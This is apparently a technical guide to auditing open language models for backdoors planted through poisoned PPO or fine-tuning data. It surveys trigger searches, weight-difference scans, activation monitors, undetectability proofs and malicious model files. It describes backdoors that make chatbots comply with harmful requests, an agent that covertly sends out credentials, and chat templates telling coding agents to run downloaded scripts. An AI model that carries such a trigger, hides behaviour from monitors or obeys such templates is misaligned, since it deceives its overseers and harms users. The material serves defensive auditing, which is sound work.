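How well these searches work also depends on the payload. Rando and Tramèr's backdoored models gave widely varying answers when triggered, so there would be no single sentence for BAIT to find. The scanner's attention and entropy signals would probably also be weaker, because a model has to use the question to comply with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw both signals weaken when the payload was insecure code, which also varies with the prompt.

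| Search | How researchers planted the test backdoors | Suitability for a backdoor learned through PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding comparison and random search | RLHF with PPO, 25% poisoning | Worked on PPO models, but used siblings with other triggers |
| Token ranking | SFT, mostly 10% poisoning | Allows varied answers, but needs the trigger among the candidates |
| Microsoft's scanner | SFT, 50% poisoning | Doubtful unless the model has memorised the trigger |
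| BAIT | Mainly fine-tuning on a fixed sentence | Poor if the answers vary |
| Self-feeding | SFT, 80% backdoor examples | Doubtful, because PPO does not train the policy to write the trigger |
| Training the model to name its trigger | SFT | Reward allows varied answers, but preparation needs the poisoned data |
| Matching activation changes to features | SFT on fixed replies | Unproven for varied answers |

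These judgements about PPO are mostly inferences from how the methods work. Researchers could test them by running each search on the competition's five models, whose weights and triggers are public, and on a clean model trained in the same way.

They should also repeat the test at lower poisoning rates. The competition used a rate of 25%, so about 10,500 of its 42,000 training prompts contained the trigger. Only about 2,100 would contain it at 5%, the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoors first worked after one epoch. The trigger's embeddings might then move much less, and Rando and colleagues leave open whether the winning methods would still find the trigger.

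## Comparing weights and activations with a reference model

A tester who searches for a trigger by running the suspect model has to guess at strings, payloads or both. With a reference model, the tester can instead look for what training changed inside the suspect model, either by subtracting one model's weights from the other's or by studying their activations. Teams in the 2024 competition compared the embeddings of PPO-trained models, but only one of the studies below tested its methods on backdoors trained with PPO.

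### What subtraction isolates

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. If W is one of the suspect's matrices and W₀ is the same matrix in the reference, the weight change is

ΔW = W − W₀

A layer multiplies its matrix by the incoming activations, a. If both models receive the same activations, the layer's outputs differ by Wa − W₀a = ΔW · a. The weight change, ΔW, contains everything that training did to the matrix between the two checkpoints, with what the models have in common subtracted out.

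The suspect model must have been trained from the reference model, or both must have been trained from the same parent model. Models trained from different random initial weights represent the same skills differently, so the difference between them is mostly noise. Among related models, the choice of reference determines which part of the training history the tester examines.

| Reference | What the weight change contains | Triggers it would hide |
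|---|---|---|
| Base model | SFT, reinforcement learning and any later edits | Those planted in pretraining |
| The suspect's own SFT checkpoint | Reinforcement learning and any later edits | Those planted in SFT or earlier |
| A clean fine-tune of the same base | Whatever the two fine-tunes learned differently | Those in the shared base |

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested their method with and without subtracting the base model's weights, using the five PPO-trained chatbots from the 2024 competition. With subtraction, it flagged 98.7% of triggered prompts in one chatbot and all of them in the other four, while falsely flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Without subtraction, it flagged every triggered prompt in two chatbots, 41% in a third and under 7% in the other two. The results for those last two are no better than chance, because this version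 also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations.

### Ranking tokens by the weight change

Training a model to react to one word must change the matrices that read that word. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this idea to look for the trigger without running the suspected model.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one backdoored version, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a prompt made the model agree with the user. The model reads this trigger as four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method has five steps:

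1. The tester runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each after a few neutral sentence openings, and records the activations that reach the early layers.
2. For each token, the tester multiplies these activations by the weight change in the matrices that read them. The length of the resulting vector is the token's raw score.
3. The tester takes about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, subtracts them from one another in pairs, and calculates the same scores. This gives a normal range for each token.
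4. The tester converts the suspect's raw scores into standard scores, which count how many standard deviations each token lies above its clean average. Each token keeps its highest standard score from any layer.
5. The tester discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, then reads off the top token.

In the example, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". A tester could then try likely completions in a paired-prompt test.

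Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Suppose a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standard score is only 0.5. Suppose "ledger" scores 3.0 in the suspect and averages 1.2 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its standard score is 9, but the raw ranking would still put the common token first. Khilar compared the two rankings on three triggers, and only the standardised ranking found a trigger token for any of them, which it did for all three.

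Khilar fixed the statistic before testing it on new triggers. The statistic then ranked a trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models: eight versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. Six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same result, but Khilar left them out of the count because they had learned the task poorly. The 14 models had only six different triggers, all of them two-word phrases at the start of the prompt, so the result is little evidence of how the statistic would perform on other kinds of trigger.

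The method may partly detect words that were frequent in the fine-tuning data. Khilar also trained each model on harmless decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", paired with correct answers. Each decoy appeared as often as the trigger, but "ledger" was in the trigger and two of the five decoys, so the model saw it about three times as often as "tally".

An earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" gives some idea of the size of this effect. When Khilar subtracted the base model, "protocol" ranked 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with only correct answers, and 18,686th in a clean model that had not seen the phrases. In the backdoored models it ranked first, third and fifth. Exposure alone therefore moved the word most of the way up the list. A tester who finds a surprising word at the top should consider whether it could have been common in the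 developer's ordinary data.

A clean fine-tune can be a better reference than the base because subtracting it removes changes that any training on the task would cause. In the same experiment, when Khilar subtracted a clean fine-tune instead of the base, the token "Zen" rose from 20th to 12th, from 168th to 37th and from 250th to 24th in three backdoored models.

A high-ranking token is evidence of what the model learned, but it does not show where in the model the backdoor operates. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the attack success rate was still 97%. A trigger token can also rank high after the backdoor is gone, as it did in one Qwen model that lost its backdoor after further clean training but whose top-ranked token was still a trigger token. Confirming a result therefore requires running the model. In six other backdoored models, deleting the recovered token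 from triggered prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, which is good evidence that the token was part of what activated the backdoor.

Testers can also use the standard scores to check whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set an alarm threshold at the highest score from held-out clean models, and every backdoored model exceeded it. In another test, two of six clean models also exceeded it because their developer had used a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing a backdoor. The clean models don't have to have learned the same task as the suspect model, but a tester should account for differences in how they were trained.

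All of these backdoors came from SFT, and none of the models had more than about 500 million parameters. Khilar notes that another method, which classifies weight changes as clean or poisoned, separated the two perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but had a ROC-AUC of only 0.65 at 7 billion. An attacker who knows how a test works may be able to defeat it.

### Monitoring the main directions of the change

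Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, also starts from ΔW but looks for triggered prompts instead of trigger tokens. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the singular value decomposition responds to one direction in the incoming activations, v, and writes along one direction in the output, u. The singular value σ measures the part's size, and the parts are ordered from largest to smallest. If fine-tuning taught the model a strong new behaviour, one of the largest parts may encode it.

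WeightWatch takes the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a later conversation if any similarity falls outside its recorded range.

If n conversations come from the same source, the chance that the newest one raises a false alarm in at least one of t directions is at most 2t/n. The newest conversation is as likely as any other to have the highest value in a given direction, so it sets a new high with probability 1/n. The same holds for the lowest value, and adding these probabilities across all t directions gives the bound. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the bound is 4%. The five PPO chatbots had lower rates, from 0.5% to 0.84%, probably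 because many directions reach their extremes on the same conversations.

The results depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

| Training method | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, five chatbots | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| LoRA, five backdoors | 100% for four, 67% for one | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| SFT of all weights, three trigger types | 56%, 73% and 99% | about 1% |

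The averages for SFT of all weights combine very different results. When two strings had to appear together, the detection rate ranged from 8% to 100% across checkpoints, so a good result at one checkpoint is weak evidence that the monitor would work at another.

The weakest LoRA result involved three alternative triggers, two of which were "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that these words were too common in the calibration data, the ordinary conversations that set the normal ranges. With rarer strings, the share of triggered prompts flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words explain only part of the problem.

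To audit a model with this method, a tester reads the calibration conversations that produced the most extreme values and looks for a pattern. This can reveal the trigger only if some of those conversations contain it. For monitoring, the calibration data should contain no triggered conversations, because they would widen the normal range and hide later ones.

The extremes also reflect ordinary training. In OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the extremes included many requests for prompts to the image generator Midjourney. The researchers traced these requests to a conversation dataset the developers had used for fine-tuning. An unusual topic among the extremes therefore needs further testing with paired prompts and the other controls for accidental habits.

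A simpler measure failed on the PPO chatbots. The researchers ran the same prompts through each chatbot and the base model, and flagged the prompts on which the two models' activations differed most. In one chatbot, this flagged 11.5% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 71.6% of those without it. PPO had trained the chatbots both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and the total difference in activations includes the effects of both. Looking at separate directions can distinguish these effects, but a tester should still run the paired-prompt and random-string controls before treating an alarm as a sign of a backdoor.

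### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Once a tester has a candidate trigger, they can use activations to study what it does inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless triggers in Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models. Three Latin words after an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. The models learned these triggers during pretraining.

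The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the models' attention output, feed-forward network (MLP) output, and residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. The translation requests were a control because a feature that merely represents French would also be active on them.

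In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best attention, MLP and residual-stream features all separated triggered prompts from the controls perfectly at layer 15, but most had little influence on the answer. Adding an attention or MLP feature to plain prompts turned at most 2% of the answers French, while adding a residual-stream feature turned 89% French. Removing selected residual-stream features cut the share of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

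In these runs, whose autoencoders had trained on extra triggered text, the German trigger's effect was harder to reproduce than to suppress. Removing features from the residual stream cut German answers from 92% to zero, but adding one never produced German. The researchers suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the language model's training text. That cannot fully explain the result, because an autoencoder trained without the trigger had a residual-stream feature at the same layer that turned 93% of answers to plain prompts German. In an audit, a feature that detects the trigger can serve as an alarm, but if the payload remains after the feature is removed, that does not rule out the trigger as its cause.

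Inserting an autoencoder can also break a backdoor, because it reproduces the activations imperfectly. In some runs, this reduced French answers to 16% and German answers to zero before the researchers had removed any feature. They therefore counted a removal test only if the payload still appeared at least half the time with the autoencoder in place, a control that other testers also need.

Antoun and colleagues tried to imitate an audit with an unknown trigger by keeping the trigger out of the autoencoders' training data. The autoencoders still contained good detectors at layer 15. But the researchers used triggered prompts to identify those detectors, which a tester who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

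Other studies have looked for the parts of a model that process a trigger. Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, disabled about 3% of a model's attention heads, the parallel units that draw on earlier tokens, and cut attack success by over 90%. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the heads involved in Gaperon's triggers overlap with those that normally set the output language, with shared heads making up 18% to 43% of the two groups combined. A backdoor may therefore use parts of the model that also do ordinary work, so testers should measure ordinary performance after disabling any heads.

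### A scanner that cleared nothing

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combines several of these ideas in one scanner. The scanner compares the model's weights with those of a clean reference when one is available, tries rare and special tokens as triggers, and checks for unusual activations. It also searches the model's answers for commands that would, for example, open a program or download a file, but does not run them.

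Tanveer tested the scanner on 22 model files, mostly without reference weights.

| Files | Marked backdoored | Marked suspicious | Marked clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Of the 18 files marked suspicious, 17 were clean, so a tester can learn almost nothing from that verdict. The stronger verdict was right all four times. But with only 17 clean files, the stronger verdict's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence, and Tanveer had refined the decision rule on some of the same files.

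The stronger verdict also depends on finding a dangerous command in the model's answers, so a jailbreak backdoor that produced harmful advice in ordinary sentences would probably not receive it.

Weight comparison revealed a change that a short behavioural check missed. One backdoored Phi-2 file gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the original on eight test prompts, but one row of its weights had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row. Tanveer also found weight anomalies after harmless fine-tuning, so a large change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. These backdoors came from direct edits to the weights, which may leave a much more concentrated trace than training does.

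### How reinforcement learning changes weights

Reinforcement learning usually alters fewer weights than SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the one PPO model, a Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, 80.8% were unchanged. The rest still amount to more than a billion altered weights, easily enough to hold a backdoor.

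The KL penalty had little effect on how many weights changed. In a GRPO experiment, 69.8% stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The training text's similarity to what the model already wrote mattered more. PPO trains on the policy's own answers, so it needs smaller adjustments. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% of weights unchanged in a Zephyr model, much like ordinary SFT. A tester therefore can't predict how much of a model has changed from the algorithm alone.

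Many of the unchanged weights did receive updates, but the updates were too small to store. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that BF16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00008 for its stored value to change, and reinforcement learning usually takes smaller steps than that. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a tolerance suited to this format. It found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The gap therefore remains, but its size depends on how "unchanged" is defined. If a developer compresses a model to 8 or 4 bits for release, rounding could easily hide changes this small.

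*GRRR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after SFT changed the weights by a relative 0.002 and 0.003 in two 7-billion-parameter models, and that the total change from the base after both stages closely resembles the change after SFT alone. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that activations after reinforcement learning also stayed closer to those of the SFT model than to those of the base. Subtracting the base from a PPO-trained model may therefore reveal mostly the effects of SFT. The SFT checkpoint is a better reference for finding something PPO added, if the developer has published it, as the Allen Institute did for Tülu 3.

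This complicates WeightWatch's excellent results on PPO models. The chatbots were made with Rando and Tramèr's recipe, which normally poisons the SFT data too, and Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the base model's weights, so the trace they detected may come from SFT. Subtracting the weights of each chatbot's SFT checkpoint instead would show whether PPO left a detectable trace of its own. The results also call for caution because the chatbots' poisoning rate was unusually high, at 25%.

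Even a small change to the weights can spread over nearly all the available directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes in four models had over 99% of the highest possible rank. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), one leading direction switches on improved reasoning but does not account for most of the total change. The study suggests that the many smaller directions affect safety and robustness. WeightWatch reads only 20 directions per matrix and could miss a backdoor among the rest. In one PPO chatbot, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the others was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so a monitor limited to the top ten would not have used it.

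Scanning a suspect's matrices without a reference should be harder still. *GRRR* reports that reinforcement learning changed the matrices' own singular values by only 0.02% to 0.03% in those two models. *ISO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also turns the matrices' main directions only slightly, whereas SFT can turn many of them by almost 90 degrees. A scan of the suspect alone would therefore mostly reflect the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This fits WeightWatch's failures without subtraction, although a different SFT stage could also explain them.

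Nobody has tested Khilar's token ranking on a PPO backdoor. It may work, because the trigger appears in the prompts during PPO and training can change how the model processes those tokens. The embedding differences in the 2024 competition show that at least some changes of this kind remained after the whole pipeline. But the scan covers only early layers, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made most of its changes in the middle ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread more evenly across layers, so the risk of the scan missing a backdoor may vary from model to model.

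The clean comparison models could be a bigger problem. *Sparsity Curse* also found that separate reinforcement learning runs, unlike SFT runs, do not share main directions of change. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60% against 37% expected by chance. Both findings can be true because two runs can change the same weights in different directions. If clean PPO runs differ this much, each token's clean scores may also vary more, and a trigger would stand out less against only five clean scores. To find out, a tester would need to train several clean models with the same PPO recipe, which takes far more compute than the scan itself.

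### What the undetectability proofs cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* defines undetectability for two levels of access. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs. A white-box tester sees every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, the training data as well. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing.

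The 2022 proof for black-box testers applies to any kind of model and relies on digital signatures, which nobody can forge without a secret key. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the white-box proof covers only networks with a single layer of random weights drawn from a known distribution, which excludes pretrained models. The 2026 study extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers.

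*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it uses a form of cryptographic obfuscation that remains impractical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for a large class of deep feedforward networks. The backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, which limits how well any test can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. If the distance is 0.01 and both kinds of model are equally common, no test that examines the weights can be right more than 50.5% of the time. Standard language models are not simple feedforward networks, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

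These proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights or manipulates the randomness used in training. A backdoor learned from poisoned labels is different, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows. If training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, then the same training procedure is a way to learn the trigger from examples. A defender who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it too. The resulting model acts as a trigger detector with an error rate of

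ε₁ · p + ε₀ · (1 − p)

where p is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, ε₁ is the share of those on which the backdoor fails to fire, and ε₀ is the share of plain inputs on which it fires by mistake. With p = 10%, ε₁ = 4% and ε₀ = 1%, the detector is wrong on 1.3% of inputs. Conversely, poisoning cannot teach a trigger rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule based on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The argument also applies to poisoned preference pairs and the whole RLHF pipeline, including Rando and Tramèr's attack.

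Kaneko's claim concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not supply those examples. The claim would be more useful to a developer who has collected triggered conversations after an incident than to a tester who has just downloaded a model. Khilar presents the token ranking as practical support for Kaneko's claim, but the connection is loose because the ranking uses no triggered examples.

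Kaneko's result also does not apply if someone has edited the weights directly, which anyone who republishes an open model can do. A weight scan that finds nothing therefore cannot prove that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, even if its original developer trained it honestly.

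## Running an audit and stating the verdict

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that the field had no standard procedure for testing open models under tampering, including backdoors inserted after pretraining. A tester with a downloaded model therefore has to choose the order of the checks, and it makes sense to start with those that require the fewest resources. Before starting, the tester should write down which payloads to look for, how many prompts to use and what result will count as positive.

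| Step | What ends the audit | What sends it on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record origin and hashes, inspect the files | A malicious program or template: reject the download | Files that match the developer's release or show no visible malice | Minutes, no GPU |
| Find the nearest trusted reference | A false claim of ancestry, if a genuine copy is available | A reference, or a note that none exists | Low for two known models |
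| Run the cheap scans | Nothing, because a scan alone cannot settle the question | Every flagged token, phrase or topic becomes a candidate | Minutes to a day of GPU time, plus any clean models to train |
| Search for more candidates | No string from the scans or the search beats the best one found in a clean model | Any string that does | Hours to days of GPU time, doubled for the clean model |
| Confirm on fresh prompts with controls | The effect disappears or matches the controls | The effect survives | About 2,700 answers per string and model |
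| Trace the cause | Records show how the behaviour got in | Without records, the cause stays unknown | Days of staff time, and far more for retraining |

### Checking the files before the model

A model download usually includes more than weights, and may contain program code and a chat template, a short script that puts every prompt into the format the model expects. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing open models. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Two had a Windows trojan attached after the weights. The other three had chat templates containing instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging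 Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026).

A paired-prompt test on one of those three models could show a strong effect for "What is", and the tester might wrongly blame the weights instead of the template. The tester should therefore compare the template with the original developer's and use the trusted version in all later tests.

The tester should also record each file's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A matching hash identifies a file but does not show that it is safe. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) used a hash to show that a model still available on another site, Ollama, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories was identical to one of the malicious files. The record should also include the date and revision, because the two trojan models gained the template that activates the trojan only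 on 26 November. Earlier downloads contain the program but not the instruction to run it.

Even loading a model can be dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that stole credentials from anyone who loaded it with custom code allowed. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reports fake copies of Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency, including one of the most popular, which contained no neural network. A tester should therefore load an unknown model on an isolated machine, with custom code disabled.

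These attacks relied on programs and instructions packaged with a model, not on triggers trained into its weights, so none of them is a confirmed case of a PPO-planted backdoor in a public model outside research. The lack of a confirmed case among them is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because a scan for malicious files would not find one trained into the weights.

### Finding a reference and the first candidates

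Testing whether two known models are related takes few resources. But Casper and colleagues point out that current methods do not handle models merged from several parents, and do not account for publishers who deliberately hide a model's ancestry or for distillation between different architectures. They also examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods. A tester may therefore have to rely on the model card, and should then say in the verdict that the ancestry is claimed but not verified.

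With a reference, the tester can run Khilar's weight scan. Preparing the base model's activations takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the tester can reuse them for every suspect model with the same base. The scan also needs five clean fine-tunes. If nobody has published suitable ones, the tester has to train them, which takes more compute.

A low score does not show that a model is free of backdoors. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the trigger's score down, and the scan named the wrong token in all eight, although the backdoors still worked every time. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the ten sets of matrices. Khilar therefore suggests listing the top token from each set instead of only the top token overall. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this would produce, but they would do little harm if the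 tester treats the ten tokens only as candidates.

Scans that run the model vary more in how much computation they need. Bullwinkel and colleagues' memory-extraction step needs only 510 outputs per model. BAIT, which searches for a fixed payload, takes longer as the vocabulary grows. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, it did not finish within 24 hours even on a model with 270 million parameters.

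*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that a tester can try for triggers that are topics or tones. The tester trains a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures how much the two models still differ on other prompts. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. Testing each suspect model takes about as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run.

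Researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above normal, which would give a tester a good idea of the trigger's topic. About 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5% for any model by definition, so the tester should look for a pattern among the highest groups rather than treat each one as a sign of a backdoor.

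The method also gave a strong signal for the planted strings in two of the 2024 competition's chatbots, but a tester who does not know the string cannot include it in the prompts. Without it, the groups of prompts that stood out were mostly harmful requests, which two models with different refusal training may process differently even if neither has a backdoor.

If these scans produce no good candidates, the tester can search more widely. At 100 short answers a second, a token ranking as large as the one in *ToxScreen* would take ten hours for the model being tested and another ten for the clean model.

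### A worked audit

Suppose someone publishes a chatbot like those Rando and colleagues made for the competition, a LLaMA-2 7B model trained with PPO to refuse harmful requests. All the results in this example are invented.

The files contain no malicious code. The tester has Meta's original LLaMA-2 7B and trains a clean chatbot from it with the same recipe, using Anthropic's public harmlessness data. The tester then compares the clean chatbot's token embeddings with those of the chatbot being audited and finds 60 unusual tokens. A random search over these tokens, using 100 screening questions, produces 20 strings worth confirming.

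The tester then takes 224 fresh harmful requests, the number Rando and Tramèr used, and generates one answer to each with and without each string. A judge that cannot see the string decides whether each answer complies. For string A, the results are:

| | Complies with A | Refuses with A |
|---|---|---|
| Complies without A | 9 | 3 |
| Refuses without A | 143 | 69 |

The compliance rate rises from 12 of 224 (5%) to 152 of 224 (68%). Only the 146 prompts on which the two answers differ show which way A pushes the model. If A had no effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact form of McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 143 to 3:

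p = 2 · Σ C(146, k) / 2¹⁴⁶, with k running from 0 to 3

C(146, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 146. The result is about 10⁻³⁸, but the effect size is more useful. The rate rises by 62.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 56 to 69).

String B makes the model comply on 14 prompts it would otherwise refuse, and refuse on 4 it would otherwise answer. This gives p = 0.031, which would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold if B were the only string tested. But among 20 strings that have no effect, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 can be as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of strings tested. This raises B's p-value to 0.62, so the tester drops B, while A's p-value remains negligible.

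The multiplier is only 20 because the tester used fresh prompts. If the tester had confirmed the strings on the screening questions, the multiplier would have to count every string the search tried. Even then, A would pass, because multiplying its p-value by the number of possible five-token strings still gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The tester runs the same search on the clean chatbot. The best string makes it comply with 41 prompts it otherwise refuses and refuse 5 it otherwise complies with, for a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Nobody planted that string, so it is a jailbreak. Statistical significance is therefore evidence that a string changes the chatbot's answers, but not that anyone planted it.

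The evidence for A is stronger because its effect is about four times as large in percentage points. In the clean chatbot, A changes only 11 answers, 6 towards compliance and 5 towards refusal. Ten random strings of the same length also have little effect on the suspect chatbot. But one clean chatbot is a small sample, and another might have a jailbreak with a larger effect. Without training records, the right verdict is "trigger-dependent behaviour of unknown cause".

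Suppose the developer then supplies the preference data. The tester compares it with Anthropic's original and finds that 10,500 of the 42,000 conversations have the string A added to the prompt and their labels swapped. A labelling mistake could explain the swaps, but not why they occur in exactly the conversations where someone inserted the string, so the tester changes the verdict to a planted backdoor.

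### How often a flag is wrong

A scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the models it flags if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of them and flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 88 | 12 |
| 99,900 clean models | 999 | 98,901 |

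Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. If the tester already had good reason to put a model's chance of having a backdoor at one in ten, the same flag would raise that chance to about 91%. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, so a tester should state the assumed rate along with the result.

The 88% is the detection rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner for fixed replies. The 1% is an assumption. Their scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a much higher false-alarm rate could easily have done the same. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about

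p = 3 / n

For 13 models, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 23%, or 21% by the exact calculation. At 21%, only about 0.4% of flagged models would have a backdoor. Showing that the rate is at most 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The clean models should also vary in base, developer and training recipe, because a different learning rate alone caused false alarms in Khilar's scan.

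In the same example, an unflagged model's chance of having a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200. But this holds only for the kind of backdoor on which the researchers measured the 88% detection rate. If the scanner cannot detect triggers learned only through PPO, a clean result leaves the chance of such a backdoor unchanged.

### What a negative result covers

| Access | What the tester can claim | What remains possible |
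|---|---|---|
| API only | The listed strings did not change this service's answers on these dates | Other triggers, or a filter that hid the payload |
| Weights | None of the listed strings made the payload more common or more probable | Longer strings, and untested topics and payloads |
| Weights and a reference | The listed scans found no unusual change from this reference | A trigger that both models share, or one trained to avoid the scans |
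| Training data and reward model | No recurring string goes with reversed labels, and no tested string reverses the reward model's rankings | A trigger from an earlier training stage, a later edit to the weights, or data the developer left out |

The 3/n rule also applies to answers. If a candidate produces no payload on 224 prompts, its average success rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 1.3%. Near-duplicate prompts give less information, so the true limit may be higher.

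A negative result also covers only the kinds of output the tester examined. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor triggered by a system date in 2026. The agent gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger, but when the trigger is present, it also makes a hidden tool call that sends out credentials. A tester who compared only the written answers would miss the backdoor.

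### Wording the verdict

The verdict should list the file hashes, the test dates, the reference model, the number of strings tried and the controls. The wording below uses the invented audit's results where they apply.

An audit that finds a planted backdoor could state its verdict like this: "Adding string A to 224 fresh prompts raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 68%. The string had no effect on a clean model. Someone had added it to 10,500 prompts in the training data and reversed their labels. We conclude that someone planted this backdoor deliberately."

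When a trigger changes a model's behaviour but the cause is unknown, the verdict might read, "String A raised compliance from 5% to 68% on 224 fresh prompts. Random strings had little effect, and string A had no effect on a clean model. We have no training records and cannot say whether anyone intended this behaviour."

If the listed tests find nothing, the verdict can read: "We tested every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, at the start and end of the prompt, and none made the model comply with harmful requests. We did not test longer strings, topics or tool calls. The model may contain a backdoor that these tests cannot detect."

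An **inconclusive** verdict could read, "The weight scan flagged three tokens, but without a clean model for comparison, we could not check whether their effects were normal. This result is not evidence that the model is safe or that it has a backdoor. Repeating the test on a clean fine-tune of the same base model could settle the question."

A tester should not report a scanner's label as the verdict. Tanveer's scanner marked every clean file it tested as suspicious, so a tester who got that label would have to report an inconclusive result. An unfinished search is also inconclusive if the tester cannot say which strings it covered.

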